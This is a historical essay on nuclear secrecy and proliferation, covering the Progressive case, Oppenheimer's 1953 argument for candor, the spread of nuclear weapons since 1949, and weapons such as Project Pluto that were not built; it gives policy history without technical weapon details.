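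In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, barred publication. He accepted that the article was not a set of instructions for building a bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. By suing, the government had revealed that Morland was at least partly right, and other people began looking for the same information. In September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter containing much of it by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had been studying the subject. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

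The general idea had stayed out of print for 28 years, even though many people knew it. But four other governments had worked it out by 1968, so for the last eleven years secrecy kept it mainly from the public and from countries without hydrogen bombs. The article removed only one obstacle for those countries, which would still have needed a reliable fission bomb, the fissile material to make one, and the detailed engineering that Morland did not have.

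## Oppenheimer's 1953 argument against secrecy at home

By early 1953 the Soviet Union had tested three atomic bombs and the United States had exploded its first hydrogen device. The American government still refused to say how many bombs it had, how powerful they were, or how many it thought the Soviet Union had. In *Atomic Weapons and American Policy*, Oppenheimer (1953) argued that this secrecy did Americans more harm than good. In the 1940s he had mostly complained that secrecy slows science, but now he was more worried that it leads a democracy into bad decisions about weapons it already has.

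Oppenheimer cleared a draft of the article with the White House before *Foreign Affairs* published it, and he could not mention the hydrogen bomb. He told readers that he had to reveal the nature of the arms race "without revealing anything", so they had to take much of his account on trust.

### The panel behind the essay

In April 1952 Secretary of State Dean Acheson appointed five consultants to rethink American policy on disarmament. Oppenheimer chaired the panel, and the other members were Vannevar Bush, two former State Department officials, and Allen Dulles, the deputy director of the CIA. The panel tried to prevent the first hydrogen test. Its members worried about leaks. A September record at the Truman Library (1952) shows Dulles asking Acheson whether they should write a report at all, since journalists might keep prying until they exposed it.

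The panel finished its main report in January 1953. According to Hewlett and Holl's summary in *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, the panel warned that the number of bombs and the power of each bomb were growing very fast. It expected that in five or ten years the Soviet Union would have enough to destroy American society beyond hope of recovery, even if the United States always had more. The panel thought Americans were complacent about this and doubted that the facts would make them hysterical.

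The panel recommended candor toward the public, more openness with allies, better air defense, withdrawal from the fruitless disarmament talks at the United Nations, and better communication with Moscow. In his essay, Oppenheimer argued publicly for candor, openness with allies, and air defense, but he thought officials should discuss in private whether and how to approach the Soviet government.

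### Keeping a lead and keeping safe

His argument runs roughly as follows:

- The Soviet Union was about four years behind the United States in atomic weapons.
- A lead of that size would lose most of its value once each country could destroy the other, and this would happen before any likely political settlement.
- The Soviet government already had the basic facts about the American arsenal.
- Secrecy about those facts therefore mainly blinded the American public, the allies and many of the officials who had to make decisions.

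Oppenheimer called the four-year figure a casual and perhaps too rough guess, and warned that the Soviet government might have planted some of the evidence. He also guessed that Soviet operations were about half as large as American ones had been four years earlier. If the same ratio held for stockpiles, the Soviet Union would get its two-thousandth bomb four years after the United States got its four-thousandth. The United States might have far more by then, but Oppenheimer wrote that the twenty-thousandth American bomb would not "in any deep strategic sense" offset the two-thousandth Soviet one.

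He gave no calculation, but a simple one shows what he meant. General Vandenberg had estimated that the United States might, with luck, intercept 20 or 30 percent of an attack. At 30 percent, 1,400 of 2,000 Soviet bombs would get through. Suppose destroying 200 cities and industrial centers would end the United States as a functioning country. That would be seven bombs for each of them. A larger American stockpile could do more damage to the Soviet Union, but it would not protect American cities from this attack.

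The main objection is that American bombers might destroy Soviet bombs on the ground. American war plans did call for a massive initial attack. The table shows how many Soviet bombs would reach the United States, assuming that air defenses stopped 30 percent of those that took off.

| Soviet stockpile | No bombs destroyed on the ground | 90 percent destroyed on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 140 | 14 |
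| 2,000 | 1,400 | 140 |

The Hiroshima bomb killed more than 70,000 people, so even 140 bombs of that size would be a catastrophe. A first strike would have to be almost perfect to protect the country from an enemy with 2,000 bombs, but it might nearly succeed against an enemy with only a few dozen. The American lead was therefore most valuable at the beginning, which also made a preventive war most tempting then.

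Safety depends on how much damage the other side can do, but policymakers had been treating a lead in weapons as if it were safety. The United States could stay four years ahead and still become less safe each year as the Soviet arsenal grew. Oppenheimer compared the two countries to "two scorpions in a bottle", each able to kill the other only by risking its own life. He also expected that delivery and defense would eventually matter more than having the most bombs.

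### "Natural technically" but "not inevitable"

In describing the arms race, Oppenheimer wrote that the growth of American atomic activities, "though natural technically, is not inevitable", because it depended on money from Congress. He added that the country had decided to increase its stockpiles and the power of its weapons.

This is hard to reconcile with the strong feasibility claim. The United States knew how to make more and better bombs, and its scientists had plenty of ideas for improving them. Oppenheimer thought this made growth natural, but that paying for it still took a political decision. Congress could have refused to increase the Commission's budget, which went from $1.6 billion in fiscal 1952 to $4.1 billion in fiscal 1953, according to a briefing the Commission's staff prepared for President-elect Eisenhower.

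But it was never likely to. Even the larger sum was only about 8 percent of the Defense Department's budget that year, and Eisenhower had already noticed that atomic weapons were relatively cheap and getting cheaper. With a hostile rival building its own bombs, refusing the money would have saved little and looked dangerous. Oppenheimer's remark therefore fits the weak form of the claim. It is also about making more of a weapon that already existed, so it doesn't show whether he thought a country could have refrained from inventing one.

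The passage also strengthens his case against secrecy. If the size of the arsenal was a choice, the public needed to know roughly what it was paying for, and it did not know.

### How secrecy affected decisions

Oppenheimer argued that secrecy damages debate because responsible people will not offer an opinion on a subject if they believe that somebody else knows the truth and they don't. He concluded that public opinion on atomic weapons could not exist. Officials who did know the facts often had nobody to discuss them with, so the facts were "too secret for discussion, and thus for thought".

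Oppenheimer's first example was former president Truman, who had publicly doubted the Soviet bomb despite being briefed on the evidence. Oppenheimer added two men he did not name, General Groves and a distinguished scientist who had led a major wartime project. Both had expressed the same doubt, and their advice to the public was wrong because they no longer had access to the evidence. They support Oppenheimer's argument better than Truman does, since Truman had seen the evidence and still disbelieved it. Oppenheimer could only suggest that it had been too secret for Truman to talk about and understand.

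His second example was a remark by a senior officer in the Air Defense Command. The officer had said that American policy was to protect the bombers that would strike back, but not really to protect the country, because that was such a big job that it would interfere with retaliation. Oppenheimer blamed this "folly" on secrecy. But the officer may have been describing the Air Force's priorities, and more open discussion might have challenged those priorities without changing them.

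Oppenheimer did not want to publish everything. He accepted that some important atomic secrets were worth keeping, at least for a time, and he did not ask for the release of weapon designs. He wanted the government to publish:

- the characteristics and probable effects of American atomic weapons;
- roughly how many there were;
- how these facts would probably change over the next few years;
- its general estimate of where the Soviet Union stood.

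Oppenheimer answered the objection that publishing these facts would help the enemy by saying that the Soviet Union could work out most of them from what was already in print and learn much in other ways. He could not prove this in public. He also argued that peace would be safer if the Soviet government knew these facts, and that it would be very dangerous if it did not, so he thought publication was right even if he had overestimated Soviet intelligence. This second argument is strongest for a country with a large arsenal, since a rival who underestimates the arsenal may take a fatal risk. A country with only a few bombs has more reason to keep quiet. Oppenheimer acknowledged that some arguments for secrecy had been better in the past.

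Others feared that the facts would make Americans despair or demand a preventive war. Oppenheimer answered that refusing to look at the threat put the country in more danger, and that the country could not really survive if its government was afraid of its own people.

### The three reforms

His first proposed reform was that officials give the public and its representatives these facts, in rough numbers and with the government's authority. Newspapers already printed a good deal about the arms race, but readers could not tell which parts were true.

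The second was to inform and consult the allies. Britain, France and Japan had less space to protect them than the United States, and the Soviet Union could threaten them sooner. Yet Europeans knew little about the weapons that were supposed to defend them. Oppenheimer was troubled to read that a main reason for not using atomic weapons in Korea was that the allies would object. He took no position on whether to use them there, but thought the decision needed a better basis than the opinions of governments that knew less than Washington.

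The third was better defense of the continental United States. He did not expect this to be a permanent solution, but it would delay the time when the Soviet Union could be confident of destroying American industry, and it might later help with arms control. Inspectors would never be able to account for all fissile material, but if defenses were good and arsenals much smaller, a country could gain a decisive advantage only by cheating on a scale too large to hide.

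### Isotopes and the case for tighter secrecy

Lewis Strauss was the most important opponent of these ideas inside the government. He and Oppenheimer had already clashed over radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements that reactors can make for medical and biological research. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission voted to allow their export to foreign laboratories, and Strauss, then a commissioner, objected. Joseph Volpe, a Commission lawyer, told him that nothing in the Atomic Energy Act made the exports illegal, and Strauss stopped speaking to him, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Eleven*.

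The dispute became public in June 1949, when a congressional committee was investigating a charge of "incredible mismanagement" against the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. According to the press caption to Getty Images' *J.Robert Oppenheimer Testifying*, Oppenheimer told the committee that he knew of no way the Soviet Union could use the isotopes to strengthen its war machine. Polenberg describes his testimony as "cavalierly dismissive" of Strauss's concerns. People at the Commission later said Strauss never forgave him, though Hewlett and Holl think this incident is not enough to explain Strauss's hostility.

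Almost five years later, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Sixteen*, Strauss claimed to have evidence that a Norwegian recipient of the isotopes was a Communist. But that would matter only if the isotopes had a military use, which Oppenheimer had disputed.

Strauss had a better case on stockpile figures. He became Eisenhower's adviser on atomic energy in March 1953 and chairman of the Commission that summer. He told a senator that the government had to weigh the value of information to Americans against its value to potential enemies. He would accept a presidential speech on the dangers of atomic war, but not "comparative arithmetic" on the two countries' stockpiles. Such caution is reasonable because a government can publish a secret later but cannot make it secret again. But Strauss was also cautious with much less sensitive material, and held up unclassified drawings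 of a particle accelerator that European physicists wanted.

In May, *Fortune* published an anonymous article by one of its editors, Charles Murphy, accusing Oppenheimer of leading a conspiracy to strip the country of its nuclear superiority. Hewlett and Holl call the article inaccurate and oversimplified. In August, the magazine published a more temperate reply to his *Foreign Affairs* essay, defending strict secrecy, especially about the stockpile. Strauss probably helped with it. He had also begun to suspect that Oppenheimer wanted candor in order to give secrets away, and this suspicion contributed to the 1954 hearing.

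### Operation Candor and Atoms for Peace

Eisenhower liked the panel's report, particularly its call for candor. But when he recommended it to the National Security Council on February 18, he also told the Council that a secret paper explaining how the hydrogen bomb worked had been lost. He valued secrecy as a way to keep the Soviet government off balance. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson objected that the facts would frighten people.

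In May a committee of the Council proposed a compromise. The government would regularly publish information about the arms race, but it would give the area that American bombs could devastate rather than the number of bombs. It would also say that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of bombs within two years and more than a thousand a few years after that. Officials called the project Operation Candor. Charles Jackson, an Eisenhower aide from the magazine business, tried to write a speech to launch it, but every draft turned into a gruesome account of destruction. He then planned a series of seven television programs.

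The Soviet test of August 1953, which involved some fusion, made both sides of the debate over candor surer of their views. Supporters thought there was now less to hide from the Soviet Union, and opponents wanted to protect whatever secrets were left. In September the television plan leaked to the press, while officials contradicted one another in public. Strauss wrongly feared that the Soviet Union had beaten the United States to the hydrogen bomb, and Wilson thought the Soviets were three or four years behind. Hewlett and Holl attribute the confusion partly to the limits of intelligence but more to extreme secrecy, which apparently kept even some commissioners from learning simple facts. This is stronger evidence for Oppenheimer's argument than the examples in his essay.

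Eisenhower drew a different lesson, and in October he gave Strauss the power to clear all official statements about hydrogen weapons. He also announced that he would not disclose details of American strength, and the press concluded that he had abandoned Candor.

Eisenhower still wanted to give a speech, and he now had a hopeful proposal to put in it, that the United States and the Soviet Union each give some fissile material to the United Nations for peaceful use. In a 1955 letter described by the Eisenhower Foundation, Jackson credited the idea to Eisenhower. Strauss at first asked what good it would do if both countries kept large amounts for weapons. The proposal became the center of Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace speech at the United Nations in December. Science History Institute's *Atoms for Peace* quotes him as saying that he had to speak "the language of atomic warfare". He warned the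 public about the danger, as Oppenheimer had wanted, but did not give the rough numbers that Oppenheimer thought people needed to judge policy.

The allies gained somewhat more. On December 3 the National Security Council adopted a policy of telling selected allies about the effects of American weapons, Soviet capabilities, and roughly how many bombs would support them in a war. Lay's *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary* (1953) sets out the policy, under which the United States would still withhold weapon designs and the total size of its stockpile. The policy assumed that much of what the allies learned would leak to the Soviet Union, and accepted this for the sake of better joint planning. That morning, before the Council met, Eisenhower ordered "a blank wall" between Oppenheimer and all secret information.

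## How far nuclear weapons spread after 1949

In November 1945 Oppenheimer said that atomic bombs would be universal "if people wish to make them universal". Nine countries now have them, fewer than one in twenty of the United Nations' 193 members. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, and estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026.

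### Forecasts and the count

John F. Kennedy expected the bomb to spread much faster than it did. In *Remarks of Senator John F. Kennedy, Dave Epps Memorial Dinner* (1959), he warned that many countries would soon have nuclear or even hydrogen bombs. He gave numbers during his 1960 presidential campaign, in a remark reprinted in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003). He did so again at a press conference on March 21, 1963, transcribed by the American Presidency Project.

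| Date of forecast | Countries Kennedy thought might have the bomb | Countries that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 10, 15 or 20 by the end of 1964 | 5 |
| 1963 | 10 by 1970 | 6 |
| 1963 | 15 or 20 by 1975 | 6 or 7 |
| 1963 | 15, 20 or 25 at some point in the 1970s | 7 or 8 |

The right-hand column is uncertain because Israel, which probably had a bomb by 1967, has never admitted it. India exploded a device in 1974 but called it peaceful and did not build an arsenal until later.

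Kennedy qualified his 1963 figures with "unless we are successful", since he was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests. The gap between his figures and the record does not prove that he misjudged the danger, because a warning can lead people to prevent what it predicts. But the treaty that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed that August still allowed underground tests, and it cannot account for the whole difference. In 1959 he had argued that Americans were wrong to think few countries could match their science and industry. He was right, since many more countries could have built a bomb than did.

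Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that had at least explored a nuclear weapons program. Seventeen of them launched one (some versions of his summary say sixteen), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its bombs, so 22 of the 31 countries, or 71 percent, have no nuclear weapons today. Fourteen of those 22 never got past exploring the idea, but more than half of the countries that launched a program, ten of seventeen, succeeded.

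Not all of the 22 gave up willingly. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, and Iraq lost what remained of its program after the 1991 Gulf War. Bleek's ten excludes Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up and sent them to Russia by 1996.

HRT's *Najveći nuklearni arsenali svijeta* (2026), from the Croatian state broadcaster, still counted nine nuclear-armed states in November 2026. That count is less certain than usual because outsiders have lost their best way of checking whether Iran has a bomb, though there is no evidence here that it does. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran has not let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, return to any of the sites that Israel and the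 United States bombed in June 2025. It has also kept them out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it declared that year. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports further strikes on nuclear sites in the war that began on February 28, 2026. Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of attack, but promised to resume its obligations when conditions allowed, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

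### Sweden, South Africa and Pakistan

Sweden began studying the bomb in 1945. It was neutral, rich and close to the Soviet Union, and it had its own uranium and a strong aircraft industry. In 1954 its supreme commander publicly called for nuclear weapons. Its defense research institute wanted to develop them and by the late 1950s believed Sweden could. The civilian nuclear program favored reactors that ran on natural uranium and could also have produced plutonium for weapons.

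The governing Social Democrats were deeply divided, with the party's women's federation leading the opposition. Parliament refused to fund weapon development but allowed research on how to protect the country from nuclear attack, which the institute interpreted broadly. This postponed the decision for a decade, during which the case for a bomb weakened. The air force and navy realized that a bomb would take money from their budgets. Although Sweden was not in NATO, its leaders had reason to expect American help in a war with the Soviet Union. The United States also offered cheap enriched uranium for power stations, on condition that Sweden did not use it for weapons, which made the domestic reactors look like a poor investment. In 1968 Sweden gave up the option and signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

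Sweden faced a threat, could afford a weapon and had a team that had asked for permission, yet it did not build one. It is about as close to a counterexample to the weak feasibility claim as one country can be. The claim can still hold if it means only that somebody, somewhere, will build a weapon, but it is wrong as a prediction about each capable country.

South Africa developed its own method of enriching uranium and built six bombs from 1979 to 1989. Its white minority government was isolated because of apartheid and feared the Soviet-backed Cuban troops in Angola. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert. American and Soviet pressure made South Africa abandon a planned test there but did not end the program.

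F. W. de Klerk ended South Africa's nuclear weapons program soon after he became president in 1989. By then Cuba had agreed to withdraw its troops from Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to bring the country out of isolation. Many people also suspect that his government did not want to leave bombs to the black majority government that would follow. South Africa dismantled the weapons, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed the bombs only in 1993. It is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, though it kept the enriched uranium, under IAEA inspection, and so could rebuild faster than a country starting from nothing.

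Pakistan decided to seek a bomb in 1972, after losing a war with India, and India's nuclear test in 1974 made the effort urgent. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was then working in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriched uranium. Urenco used centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate the lighter uranium from the heavier. A centrifuge plant is smaller than the American wartime enrichment plants and uses far less electricity. Khan went home in December 1975 with copied designs and, perhaps more usefully, a list of the companies that supplied the parts.

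Pakistan then bought what it could not make, often from European firms whose products fell outside the export controls of the time. China reportedly gave it a bomb design. By most accounts Pakistan could make a bomb by the mid-1980s, and it tested several in May 1998, a few weeks after India tested its own. American pressure was inconsistent. The United States cut off aid over the enrichment program in 1979, resumed it when it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan, and cut it off again in 1990.

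Khan's theft was a clear failure of secrecy, but the stolen drawings were only part of what Pakistan needed. Even with a determined government and a weapon design from abroad, Pakistan spent about a decade buying and building equipment before it had enough enriched uranium for a weapon. Once Khan had the drawings, stricter control of parts might have delayed Pakistan more than stricter secrecy.

### What slowed the spread

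Fissile material is still the hardest thing to get. India's 1974 device used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, the main nuclear exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and under what conditions. Pakistan got around the group's controls, but they make a weapons program slower, more expensive and easier to notice.

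The drafters of the 1946 plan for international control feared that civilian reactors would bring many countries close to a bomb. Researchers disagree about whether this happened. *Spreading Temptation* examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and finds that even seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists, made weapons programs more likely. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that countries with nuclear energy programs were not significantly more likely to seek weapons, and argues that such programs create political obstacles to building them. The studies measure different things, since a country can receive training or a research reactor without running a power program. A government that already wants a bomb may also seek civilian help, which would make the help look more dangerous than it is. Dozens of countries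 have used nuclear technology for decades without building a weapon.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, added a legal commitment. Its terms are a bargain:

- The five countries that had exploded a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, but must not help others get them and must negotiate toward disarmament.
- All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and let IAEA inspectors check that they are not diverting nuclear material.
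- In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first. A history republished on the website Bunk compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, "more signal than barrier". France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, which all had active weapons programs, also stayed out. Iraq joined but ran a secret program that inspectors missed until after the 1991 war, which led the IAEA to seek wider powers. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

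This kind of arrangement, a ban with inspections, has worked better than Oppenheimer and his fellow consultants expected when they rejected it as unworkable. Almost every country has joined, and few members are known to have tried to cheat. This is probably because most of them did not want a bomb badly enough, so inspectors mainly had to reassure neighbors who were also willing to do without one. The consultants had the much harder task of designing a system to restrain the Soviet Union.

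Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, explain a country's decision by the threat it faces, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection it gets from allies. In their account, a country without a serious threat has little reason to build a bomb. A weak country that does face one may be attacked before it finishes, unless an ally protects it, but an ally that seems reliable also makes the bomb less necessary. Japan and West Germany had the industry to build bombs but relied on American protection. The United States also used the threat of withdrawing its support to stop weapons programs in South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s.

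Some governments saw no use for a bomb. *Nuclear Politics* (Debs and Monteiro 2016) opens with a remark by Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984: "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." Cost matters most to a government that sees no threat. Pakistan paid for a bomb even though it was far poorer than Sweden, which did not build one.

These causes are difficult to separate because they often acted together. Sweden had already lost interest in the bomb when it signed the treaty, so the treaty confirmed that decision more than it caused it. None of these causes depends on keeping physics secret. Controls on equipment involve some secrecy about engineering, but inspectors, allies and suppliers can slow down a country whose scientists already know how a bomb works.

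### A bomb design from open sources

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs American nuclear weapons, set out to learn how much protection secrecy gave. It called the project the Nth Country Experiment, after the unknown next country to get the bomb. Two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, had to design a weapon using only published sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The aim was a weapon that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations", as quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

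The National Security Archive has published the surviving records, with heavy deletions. The physicists received security clearances because their own work would be restricted data, but they had to avoid classified information. They could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody gave away an answer through a facial expression. The laboratory had planned for one year, but the physicists took about three, with what the records call three man-years of work.

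Dobson and Selden then toured government agencies and presented their results in the style of a television news program. They didn't learn whether their design was any good until after their last briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapon designer, told Dobson that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

The physicists chose the harder of two kinds of fission bomb, partly because they found it more challenging and appealing. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem. The choice is a small example of the attraction Oppenheimer described as "technically sweet", and it slowed the work down.

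The experiment is good evidence that secrecy about the basic design of a fission bomb offered little protection by the mid-1960s, but it has several limits. Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They used the laboratory's computers and unclassified library. They also reported possible security leaks at the laboratory and in the published literature, but censors have deleted the details, so it is impossible to judge how much the leaks mattered. The three also knew that a bomb would work, which the scientists at Los Alamos had not known. They did not think they could design a credible hydrogen bomb without tests.

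Most importantly, nobody built anything. The physicists' own report estimated that the plants for making plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people. The three man-years of design work cost almost nothing by comparison. The experiment therefore supports the view that a lack of material, more than a lack of ideas, keeps countries from building the bomb. Publishing designs could still do harm, since even a modest saving of time helps a country that already has the material.

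### Skills that documents do not pass on

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that a known design can still be hard to reproduce. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their distinction between explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and store in documents, and tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and perhaps nobody can. People usually have to learn tacit knowledge from another person or by practice.

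MacKenzie and Spinardi first pointed to Los Alamos. In a summary of their work for The Independent, they recalled that the physicist Eugene Wigner had advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed American weapon designers, who said their work relied on judgment that took years to learn. Finally, they pointed out that later countries generally took longer than the United States had, even though they knew the bomb was possible and some had information from earlier projects, which suggests that these countries were reinventing the bomb more than copying it.

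If this is right, knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons could fade. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, the weapons would become "uninvented" in a qualified sense, because a later generation would have to rediscover much of the skill. Frank had made part of this argument in the 1960s, when he told audiences that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that passing on understanding was much harder.

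Libya fits the argument well. It bought centrifuges and parts from Khan's network, which also supplied bomb design documents, but it still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up its weapons program in 2003.

However, later countries may have been slower for reasons unrelated to skill. China and Pakistan had less money and industry than the wartime United States, and nearly every country had trouble getting fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi's comparison cannot separate these causes from a lack of skill. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, asks how essential tacit knowledge is, and lists enriched uranium or plutonium, specialists, money and capable institutions among the other things a country needs.

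The Nth Country Experiment is also a problem for MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument, because three people with no weapons experience produced a design that an expert thought would work. They could reply that it did not test the skills needed to make the parts, but the scientists at Los Alamos also began with no experience of building bombs and acquired it in a little over two years. Lost skill would delay a well-funded project but not stop it. A country can also gain skill from foreign specialists, as the Soviet Union did from Germans after the war, and can buy machines that replace some of it. The designers interviewed also had an interest in stressing that their judgment was hard to replace, because they faced a ban on nuclear tests in the 1990s.

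The argument is most convincing as an explanation of delay. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of taking a weapons program apart, along with dismantling its materials and institutions and changing how people think about the weapons.

### One rival or every country

A monopoly ends as soon as the strongest and most determined outsider succeeds, as the Soviet Union did in 1949. For the bomb to become universal, poor countries would have to build it too, along with countries that face no threat and those whose allies would punish them for trying. How quickly a monopoly ends is therefore a poor guide to how far a weapon will spread.

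Five countries had tested a bomb by the end of 1964, less than twenty years after the first test. In the 62 years since then, five more have acquired nuclear weapons, and one of those gave them up. Oppenheimer was right in 1945 that a bomb would not be too hard or too expensive for a strong country to build. His condition "if people wish" mattered more, because most governments did not want one. Iraq and Libya did want a bomb but failed to get one.

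SIPRI reports that some world leaders now advocate nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack, and that debates in East Asia, Europe and the Middle East in 2025 suggested these weapons could play a larger role in the plans of countries that have none. In May 2026 the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran and argues that such conferences should not focus on regional disputes. The treaty still binds its members, but Japan, Germany and several other countries could build a bomb within years, and they refrain largely because of political decisions that later governments could reverse.

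## Feasible weapons that were not built or were given up

Sweden gave up its nuclear weapons program, but other countries already had nuclear weapons, so its decision doesn't refute the strong claim that every feasible weapon gets built. Only a feasible weapon that nobody built would do that. The Cold War produced several candidates, but a government may drop a weapon because it works badly or because it has something better, and such cases are weak evidence of restraint. Another government may also take up the same idea decades later.

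### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. American scientists were considering the idea by 1941, partly because they feared that Germany would try it. In May 1943 Oppenheimer wrote to Fermi about a plan to poison German food with radioactive material. For practical reasons, he recommended delay and advised against trying the plan unless it could poison enough food to kill half a million people.

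After the war the American army tested radiological munitions in Utah but abandoned the work in the 1950s. The Soviet Union ran its own tests, and Britain studied the idea. None of the three is known to have put such a weapon into service. The radioactive material decayed in storage, endangered the soldiers who handled it, and took up reactor time that could have been used to make plutonium. By 1954 it was also clear that a large hydrogen bomb would contaminate a huge area anyway.

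In 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty banning radiological weapons, but the negotiations never produced one. Armies have still done without these weapons for seventy years, most likely because they never wanted them much.

### Aircraft and missiles with nuclear engines

From 1946 to 1961 the United States spent about $1 billion trying to build a bomber that could fly for days on nuclear power. Engineers ran jet engines on reactor heat in ground tests. They also flew a bomber carrying a working reactor, although the reactor did not power the plane. Protecting the crew from radiation was very hard. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pluto* (1964), the airplane had to carry more than 100,000 pounds of shielding.

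The American program to build a nuclear-powered bomber had a Soviet rival. In 1958 an American trade magazine even reported, wrongly, that the Soviet Union was already flying one. But President Kennedy canceled the program in March 1961, telling Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a very remote prospect. The Soviet Union flew a similar test plane in the early 1960s and then gave up too. This is a poor example of restraint, because engineers on both sides had failed to make a good weapon.

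Project Pluto is a much better example of a feasible weapon that was not built. It was a planned unmanned cruise missile driven by a nuclear ramjet, an engine that takes in air at high speed, heats it in a reactor and pushes it out of the back. The missile would have flown at three times the speed of sound, as low as 500 feet, for at least a day. Because it had no crew to protect, it would have needed only a few thousand pounds of shielding. In 1958 Theodore Merkle, who led the work at the Livermore laboratory, said engineers already knew enough to build the engine: "It is just a question of do you want it or not?" In May 1964 a full-power test of the reactor was a complete success.

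Air & Space Forces Magazine estimated that a hundred Pluto missiles would cost less than $1 billion and have the striking power of sixty missile submarines. An association that supported the Air Force owned the magazine, so these figures are probably generous, but they show that some informed people thought Pluto was a bargain.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara did not want Pluto. He thought the country's long-range ballistic missiles, on land and in submarines, would be safe from attack for many years, and that new strategic weapons were mostly a waste of money. His department kept the project going at about $20 million a year without saying it needed the missile. Congress had supported the project but had grown tired of this. One committee refused to pay for further ground tests unless the department committed to flight tests, which would have cost $200 million to $500 million. Another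 then cut the budget to $1 million, to put the project in storage until somebody had a use for it.

Pluto ended that July. *SLAM*, a history on a website about the company that designed the missile's body, says the Defense and State Departments stopped it for "being too provocative". Many people feared that the Soviet Union would feel compelled to build one too, and the reactor would have released radioactive particles along the missile's path. *Project Pluto*, a history hosted by Chapman University, mentions the danger to allies whose territory the missile would cross at low altitude, but it also lists the success of ballistic missiles as a reason. The 1964 article discusses the missing military requirement at length and doesn't mention provocation. The diplomatic objections and the lack of a military need probably both mattered, but it is hard to believe that the objections would have won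 if the United States had had no other way to reach Soviet targets.

In 2018, more than fifty years after Pluto was stopped, President Putin announced that Russia was developing its own nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik. In October 2023 he said Russia had tested it successfully, though C4ISRNet's *Russia tested nuclear-powered missile with global range, Putin says* (2023) noted that many Western experts were skeptical of the project. The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026) reported in August 2026 that both of Russia's aircraft for tracking missile tests had arrived at an Arctic airfield, a possible sign of another test. The Burevestnik was one of six weapons that Putin presented in 2018. In November 2026, Charter 97's *Ядерное фиаско Кремля* (2026), a summary of a *Newsweek* article, said nobody had yet confirmed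 whether some of the six were ready for combat.

Putin presented these weapons as an answer to American missile defenses. Pluto's supporters had likewise argued in 1964 that a low-flying missile could get past defenses designed to stop ballistic ones. Ballistic missiles made Pluto unnecessary only as long as governments expected those missiles to get through. Once the Russian government began to doubt this, it revived the idea.

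### Teller's 10-gigaton bomb

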